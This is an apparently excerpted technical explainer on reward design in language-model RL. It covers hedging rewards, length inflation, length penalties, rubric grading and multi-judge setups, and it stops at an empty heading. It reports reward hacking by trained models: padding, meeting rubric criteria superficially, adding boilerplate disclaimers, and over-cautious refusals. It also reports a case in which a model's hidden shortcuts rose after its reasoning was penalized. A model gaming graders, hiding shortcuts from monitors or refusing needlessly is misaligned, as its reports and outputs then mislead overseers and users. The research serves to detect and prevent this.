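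Some questions don't call for a hedge. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for clear answers without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. In one example, the question is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI accepts the reply "Yes, of course they should!" but counts it as a violation to call this a complex question with many perspectives.

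To reward useful hedges and not empty ones, a developer can have the policy end each reply with one final answer and a percentage for its confidence. A program extracts both and sends the judge only the question, the reference and the final answer, so that hedging words can't affect the verdict on correctness. A second request shows the judge the whole reply, with instructions like these:

1. If the reply ends with several answers and doesn't choose one, mark it "no single answer".
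2. Copy the stated confidence. If there is no number, write 100%, even if the reply contains words such as "possibly".
3. Mark each other qualification "specific" if it explains what is uncertain and why, or "empty" if it would fit almost any answer.

"The two biographies I know of give different years" is specific, while "historical dates can be uncertain" is empty.

The program then calculates the reward from the correctness verdict and the stated confidence, using the calibration reward described earlier. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right. If the model states 70% confidence, the answer earns 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49 on average. If the model says only "possibly", the program treats the answer as 100% confident and it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 on average, so the vague hedge doesn't help. A reply with no single answer can earn 0, the same as a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

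An answer can lose a small fixed amount for empty qualifications. It is safer not to give a bonus for specific ones, because the model could earn it by inventing reasons for doubt. The judge may also misclassify qualifications, so its classifications need a separate check against human labels.

During training, the developer can compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers. If the gap shrinks while the hedging rate rises, the model is probably adding hedges to answers that don't need them.

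## Keeping reward models from inflating length

Training against a reward model often makes replies longer, whether or not the extra words help the reader. The growth can come from the reward model scoring long answers higher or from the formula that turns rewards into updates, and the two causes need different fixes. A plain length penalty shortens replies, but in one set of experiments it also made the model less accurate and more confident.

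### How a preference for length reaches the policy

When people compare two answers, they often choose the longer one because it covers more. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself, and reinforcement learning then makes long replies more common.

A small preference for length in the comparisons can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens. By the usual formula for reward models, that corresponds to a gap of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points. If the reward model applies the same rate to every length, 1,000 extra tokens are worth 2 points, or an 88% preference, even if nobody ever compared answers that far apart in length.

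GRPO can amplify the effect. Four equally good replies of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens would differ by only 0.2 points from one to the next. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as if the replies differed greatly in quality.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied length inflation with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in three settings: WebGPT (web questions with human comparisons), Stack (technical questions ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). In each setting, they trained one model with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward based only on length. The length reward, 1 − |length/L − 1|, is highest when the reply has the target length L (120 to 250 tokens, depending on the setting).

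A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, then compared each trained model's replies with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length didn't explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
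| Win rate, trained with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained replies | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward matched the reward model to within two points in every setting. The judges may have favoured long replies, but the last row suggests that this doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight replies from the starting model was longer on average than the replies from length-only training, yet it won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the anchor to the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the anchor, the length-only win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

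The obvious remedies worked poorly. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the reward model's preference for long answers but cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stalled training in two of the three settings.

### Do newer reward models still favour length?

These results are from 2023, and developers have since tried to remove the preference from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one from OpenAssistant, based on a small network called DeBERTa. For each grade-school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the right answer (477 words).

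Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one. If length doesn't matter, accuracy should be the same whether the right answer is concise or verbose. All five models showed a gap, but in different directions. The older model was at chance when the right answer was concise and did well when it was verbose, so it was mostly choosing the longer answer. Several of the newer models did worse when the right answer was verbose, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data.

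A second test gave different results for the newer models. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 replies to each prompt from a small Llama model and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set. A positive correlation means the reward model tends to score longer replies higher.

| Reward model | Chat prompts | Mathematics problems |
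|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 | +0.30 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.02 |

Three of the four newer models still slightly favoured longer replies on chat prompts, and all four were close to neutral on mathematics. The newer models may penalize a rewrite that nearly triples an answer's length but not ordinary variation in length. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task and the kind of extra text as well as the model's age, though these tests included only one older model.

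Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the preference from inside the reward model. They averaged its internal states for verbose right answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a "length direction" p. Before the reward model calculates a score, the method replaces its internal state h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this cut the older model's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

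For Skywork Llama 8B, however, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The researchers had found the direction using mathematics problems, where recent models tended to penalize verbosity, but this model already favoured longer answers on RewardBench 2. When they used chat prompts to find the direction instead, the average size of the correlation on new chat prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Developers should therefore measure and correct the bias on the kind of prompts used in training.

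### Rescaling rewards by relative length

Even a weak preference for length can matter over a long training run. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model. They compared plain GRPO with their own method, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), on two sets of chat prompts, with LLM judges scoring the responses.

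| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto: score | Arena-Hard-Auto: tokens | AlpacaEval: score | AlpacaEval: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's replies on Arena-Hard-Auto. GR³ left the length almost unchanged and scored slightly higher, so the gain in score did not require longer replies. GRPO lowered the smaller model's AlpacaEval score.

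GR³ multiplies each reward R by a factor that depends on the reply's length ℓ and the average length ℓ̄ in its group:

R × 1/(1 + αℓ/ℓ̄).

The experiments used α = 0.33, so a reply of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one of twice the average length keeps 60%, and a very short one keeps nearly all of it. Because each reply is compared with others to the same prompt, a question that needs a long answer doesn't put all of its replies at a disadvantage. A fixed limit doesn't adjust to the question in this way. When Li and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with a 4,000-token limit, it scored 32.5% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 41.0% for GRPO and 44.0% for GR³.

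Multiplying also makes it harder for a poor reply to score well just by being short. Replies in the invented group below average 1,000 tokens. The last column shows the reward minus 0.5ℓ/ℓ̄.

| Reply | Tokens | Original reward | Multiplied (GR³) | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent but long | 1,600 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Good | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Poor and short | 400 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

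Both methods favour the good reply of average length, but subtraction also ranks the poor reply above the excellent one. A smaller deduction would avoid that here, although Li and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

The factor α can still be too large. At α = 1, replies became much shorter but were little better than the starting model's. The researchers therefore ran a short trial at the start of training to find the largest α at which a reply of average length with the group's best reward would almost always keep a non-negative advantage. They also dropped groups in which every reply earned the top reward, since only length would separate those replies.

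This method works only if rewards are never negative. Li and colleagues ensure this by converting the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1. If a wrong answer could receive a negative reward, the multiplier would reduce the penalty when that answer was long. The multiplier for excess hedges would have the same problem.

Adding a constant to make every reward positive can discourage the model from answering. At λ = 3, adding 3 gives 4 points for a right answer, 3 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If a typical answer keeps about 75% of its reward after the length factor is applied, and a very short "I don't know" keeps nearly all of it, a right answer is worth 3.01 points and an abstention about 3. The model would then need to be more than 99% sure before answering. Applying the length factor only to right answers and leaving the original penalty unchanged is safer, because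 the confidence needed to answer then rises only from 75% to 80%.

### Longer replies from the training formula

Replies can also grow when the grader neither rewards nor penalizes length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller share of the advantage.

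Suppose a group has two right answers, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, each with an advantage of −1. One answer of each kind has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. The table shows the weight on each token, leaving out factors that are the same for all four answers.

| Answer | Divided by its own length | No division by length | Divided by the group's 2,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
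| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +1 | +0.00045 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +1 | +0.00045 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 | −0.00045 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.00045 |

In the first column, training discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. The same division favours short right answers, so the effect on average length depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on right answers favours shorter replies, while training only on wrong ones favours longer replies. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that training on wrong answers contributed significantly to the growth in length.

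Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length, as in the second column, and also the division by the standard deviation. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as in the third column. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, uses this version. Both corrections give every token in the example the same weight for the same advantage. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, an older training algorithm, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO.

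The original formula can also distort what a model learns about abstaining. In a group with one right answer, right-or-wrong marking might give both "I don't know" and a wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. Divided by length, that is −0.05 per token for a 5-token abstention and −0.0005 per token for a 500-token wrong answer, so training discourages each token of the abstention 100 times as strongly. The difference is much smaller if the model reasons at length before it abstains.

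*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when replies get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. Dr. GRPO won't help if the reward model is the cause. The GRPO formula that Li and colleagues give already doesn't divide by each answer's length, which suggests that the reward model caused the doubling in their runs. To look for the cause, a developer can track the length of right and wrong answers separately. Growth mainly in wrong answers suggests a problem with the formula. The developer can also check whether the grader scores padded copies of the same answers higher.

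### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when training penalizes length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general chat prompts with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting for 600 steps with each of four random seeds.

They then tested the models on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, where the models had to write their own answers and state their confidence, and on 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

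| | Before training | No length penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 (23–28) | 30 (26–34) | 41 (32–50) |
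| Ranking accuracy of confidence | 71% | 72% (71–74) | 71% (67–74) | 65% (62–69) |

The heavier penalty shortened replies by 17%, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 4. Stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. The runs without a penalty showed no such damage, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it. At 4 points, the reduction in length was clear but the other changes were borderline.

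When a developer removes one way to earn reward, training pushes the model more toward the others, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Training is likely to reduce hedging because hedges use tokens and reward models tend to score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". Under a length penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, removing a ten-token hedge also raises the score by 0.8 points.

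This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't directly test whether the reward model favoured confidence in these runs. They consider it unlikely that the penalized models declined more questions, which would lower accuracy, but they didn't measure abstention. The interval of 29–52% also leaves the size of the drop quite uncertain.

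The penalty was also severe. Adding 100 tokens lowered a reply's score by 8 points, which under the usual formula corresponds to a 99.97% preference, so the extra tokens had to make the reply overwhelmingly better to offset the penalty. Replies were limited to 256 tokens and grew by only 12 without the penalty, so there was little inflation to correct. The heavier penalty made replies shorter than they had been before training. The experiment covered one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A milder penalty might do less harm to a model whose replies had doubled in length.

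Other behaviours can change instead of confidence. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of penalty with other models and found that the remaining reward hacking took the form of over-cautious refusals. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. In the twelve training runs, however, the models did not become clearly more or less likely to change their answers when a user objected.

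### Why fixed test sets miss the damage

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might check that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still prefers the better answer in most pairs. The policy then writes new answers, in which length may relate differently to confidence and accuracy.

A simplified version of Lamparth and colleagues' mathematical argument shows why this matters. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, each on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The developer removes length from the sum. With an anchor of strength β, the average confidence after training then changes by

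−(correlation of length and confidence)/β,

and average accuracy changes in the same way, using its own correlation with length. These correlations come from the starting model's answers, not from the test set. The table uses β = 1.

| Starting model's longer answers | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate (−0.5), equally confident (0) | 0 | +0.5 |
| More accurate (+0.5), less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

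The correction helps the first model and harms the second, but the reward model and the test set are the same in both cases, so every score calculated from them is identical. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds for any test that uses only the fixed answers, even if it includes perfect quality labels. The proof assumes that the test answers differ from the starting model's. If they came from that model, a developer could in principle reweight them to predict the effect of training, but the prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers the model rarely gave before.

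A published correction by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. The researchers found that, on chat prompts, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among replies to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Skywork Qwen 0.6B went from mildly favouring longer replies (+0.09) to favouring shorter ones more strongly (−0.23). The correction can overshoot because prompts that call for long answers may also have higher average rewards, which is little help in judging which of two replies to one prompt should score higher. GRPO compares only replies to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects training.

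### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally produced a related effect in a small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its model of that name, describes the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant once the grader could no longer see the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop.

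If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the underlying problem got worse.

### Checking a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of methods for reducing biases in reward models, and none reported enough evidence to show that the method had removed a bias without making another one worse. They recommend testing the policy's new answers with and without the correction. A short training run is enough for a first test. An option that takes less compute is to sample many replies to each prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

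The comparison should include length, stated confidence, flattery and accuracy on questions with known answers. In the experiment above, the damage showed up on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, so at least one accuracy test should require the model to write its own answers. The grader that measures quality also needs to be independent of the reward model, or it may share the same biases.

Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another. Developers should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves all the gaps between scores, the reward model still ranks answers the same way, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model becomes twice as strong relative to the reward.

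If quality falls, the correction may be too strong, so the developer can try weaker versions and use one that improves on the uncorrected model. If every strength lowers quality, the correction is probably removing useful detail along with the padding.

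## Grading long answers against a checklist

A long answer to a medical question may make dozens of claims, some of them false or irrelevant. When an LLM judge grades the answer with a rubric, the penalty for a false claim depends on the rubric's criteria and on how the grader combines the verdicts on them, usually in a weighted sum. Under many rubrics, false claims barely lower the score.

### What an extra claim earns

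The first case is a grader that checks every claim in a reply. The calculations here are illustrations and assume the grader makes no mistakes. The policy could add one more claim, which is true with probability q.

If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses none, adding a claim with probability q of being true raises the expected score by q points, so a model gains from adding any claim that might be true, however doubtful.

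If a true claim earns one point and a false claim loses λ points, adding a claim that is true with probability q changes the expected score by q − λ(1 − q). This is positive only when q > λ/(1 + λ), which is the answering threshold applied to each claim.

A grader could also score the share of claims that are true. Suppose the reply has n claims, of which k are expected to be true. Adding a claim that has probability q of being true changes the expected share from k/n to (k + q)/(n + 1). This is an improvement only when q > k/n, meaning the new claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the reply.

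For example, a policy could make ten claims about a drug, whose probabilities of being correct are 95%, 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 30%. It makes the most likely ones first.

| Claims made | True, on average | False, on average | Score, no cost | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 95% |
| 6 | 5.35 | 0.65 | 5.35 | 4.70 | 3.40 | 89% |
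| 8 | 6.65 | 1.35 | 6.65 | 5.30 | 2.60 | 83% |
| 10 | 7.40 | 2.60 | 7.40 | 4.80 | −0.40 | 74% |

With no penalty for errors, the policy scores best by making all ten claims. With a penalty of 1, it scores best by making eight, and with a penalty of 3, by making six. Under the share rule, it scores best by making only one or two, so a model trained this way would learn to say very little.

None of these rules prevents padding. "Drugs can have side effects" is certainly true, so it earns a full point under any penalty and raises the share of true claims. Grading also requires a standard for which claims are worth making, and a checklist can provide one by giving credit only for listed content.

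### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Some criteria require an answer to include something, such as at least three symptoms, while others require it to avoid something, such as fabricated facts. Rubrics tend to consist mostly of the first kind, because listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong.

The policy normally has no access to the rubric, but it can still raise its score by including more content. Suppose a rubric has 50 points, and an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 of them. If no absence criterion applies to the sentence, it adds 0.5 points on average, so the policy should include it to maximize its expected score.

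A criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" only weakly discourages adding a sentence that might be false, because a reply can fail it only once. Say the criterion is worth 4 points, the reply has a 40% chance of being free of errors so far, and the new sentence has a 20% chance of being false. The sentence then loses 0.4 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.32 points on average, less than the 0.5 it gains. Once the reply contains one error, further errors lose no more points under this criterion.

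### Replies that win only when the judge has the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but supplied no rewards.

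The weaker judge was too lenient, and training made this worse. At regular checkpoints, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. In medicine, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases across all runs, the criterion required several things and the reply included only some of them.

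A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, replies grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The panel preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4% when it didn't.

The table shows the share of the medical rubrics' weight in each of two groups of criteria, and how often replies met the criteria in each group before and after training. Another 1.1% of the weight fitted neither group.

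| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
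| Nothing that the rubric rules out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical reply. A rubric can therefore encourage routine caution as well as extra facts.

When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The instructions may have exaggerated the decline, because the panel had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply and rate correctness by the number of false claims rather than their share.

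When Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt at different points in training, those that met more presence criteria were usually longer (a correlation of 0.53) and tended to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). This is what one would expect from a grader that rewards content and rarely penalizes errors. They caution that these correlations don't show that presence criteria caused the extra length, and they didn't train a model on a rubric with more weight on absence criteria.

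### Why shorter replies were not enough

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that the main fault is adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, a reply can make up for missing the most important point by meeting several easy criteria. When told "My baby has a fever", a model trained this way wrote 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had set for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

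The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. "Coverage" is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. An LLM judge scored both, and each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

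| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, replies 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, all must hold | 36.8 | 35.0 |
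| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Shortening the replies recovered about 1 of the 28 points lost. Grouping the original criteria recovered 9, and having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered 11.

Length may still be part of the problem. The weighted-sum model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, so its replies were still more than twice as long after the 42% cut. But length alone can't explain the difference, since the model trained on rewritten groups did better with replies that averaged 9,800 characters, longer than the shortened ones.

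Requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time and the key one 20% of the time, independently. If the reward is the fraction of criteria met, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.1/3 = 0.033 to the average reward. If all three must hold, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Raising the key criterion to 30% then adds 0.081, while raising an easy one to 100% adds only 0.018.

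With this strictness, if the policy never meets the key criterion, every reply in a group gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. When the study merged each checklist into a single pass-or-fail description, all replies got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled groups. Appropriateness was as good as with several groups of criteria (36.9), but coverage fell to 33.5.

Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the results also don't show that strict grouping is better than lenient grouping. The successful versions all avoid rewarding each small criterion separately. Even so, they all remained at least 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Rewards were still added up across groups, so extra material could still increase the total.

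Mahmoud and colleagues blame the lack of criteria for what an answer should leave out, and that may also contribute. Each rewritten group of criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* included a condition that made the group fail, such as delaying urgent care. Removing most of these conditions lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, but runs of the same method also differed by about that much.

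The effect of weighted-sum training on appropriateness varied by subject. On comparable tests, it lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them into groups recovered 7.5.

A developer can check for this weakness before training by editing existing replies and scoring them again. In the medical test, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on a reward like this is likely to teach a model to mention more items without discussing them.

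### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The grader scores all replies to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A fixed trick for meeting one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check progress. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The late scores are averages over steps 400–600.

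| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard: best | HealthBench-Hard: late | ResearchQA: best | ResearchQA: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the best checkpoint without dropout scored 10 points higher than the late average with it, so stopping at the right time mattered more. On HealthBench-Hard, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than leaving out none. Each setting had only one run.

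Dropout works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. With three such criteria, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the late scores on both tests at every model size.

On average, dropout only scales the reward differences between replies. It makes rewards that depend on one criterion noisier, but adding a doubtful claim still raises the average reward if nothing in the rubric penalizes it.

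Changing the weights didn't help in either study. Tripling the weight of critical criteria slightly lowered appropriateness in the medical experiment above. Yang and colleagues tested a published method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's replies differ. It scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard late in training, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training.

A developer can decide when to stop training by periodically grading a sample with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled replies, and measured how much less probable those replies were without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the policy learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising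 until near the end, even in the runs where the panel's score had begun to fall.

### Different judges, different lengths

The choice of judge also affects answer length, even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with five different judges. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating.

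The table shows four of them. The researchers measured length on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with replies cut off at 1,024 tokens. The last column comes from a larger set, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

| Training judge | Average characters | Score, short limit | Score, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1,610 | 26.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 31.0 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 29.6 | 33.9 |
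| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 31.7 | 33.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 20.8 | 32.2 |

Under the short limit, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored below the untrained model, probably because 97% of its replies reached about 4,000 characters and many would have been cut off. Under a longer limit, it scored higher than the model trained with Gemini. A comparison of judges can therefore depend on the test's length limit. These results also show that using one overall score doesn't by itself prevent long replies.

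Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini shortened replies to 1,815 characters and raised the short-limit score from 29.6 to 31.4. The short limit favours concise replies, though, and this comparison didn't measure factual accuracy or calibration, both of which a length penalty worsened in the experiments with reward models.

Liu and colleagues also trained with two judges at once. Averaging the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek gave a HealthBench score of 30.7, between the results for each judge alone. The score rose to 34.7 when they ignored the roughly 5% of replies on which the judges disagreed most. They did this by giving each of those replies the average reward of the others in its group, which made its advantage zero.

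Their best version paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and gave more weight to the more confident judge. It calculated an average rating and a variance from the probabilities each judge assigned to the ratings 1 to 5, then weighted each average by 1/(1 + variance). If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 1 and 5, the second has an average rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2 = 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

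Combined with the rule for disagreements, this scored 36.4, compared with 33.9 for the best single judge. The advantage may be partly chance. With the first pair of judges, loosening the rule slightly, so that it ignored 2% of replies instead of 5%, lowered the score on the smaller set from 33.0 to 27.3. Such a large change from a small adjustment suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. On GPQA science questions, where the researchers ran each method five times, the gain over the best single judge was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

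Using two judges also can't correct a bias they share. If both reward long replies, their scores for those replies will agree, and the rule for disagreements won't change them.

### How HealthBench scores now account for length

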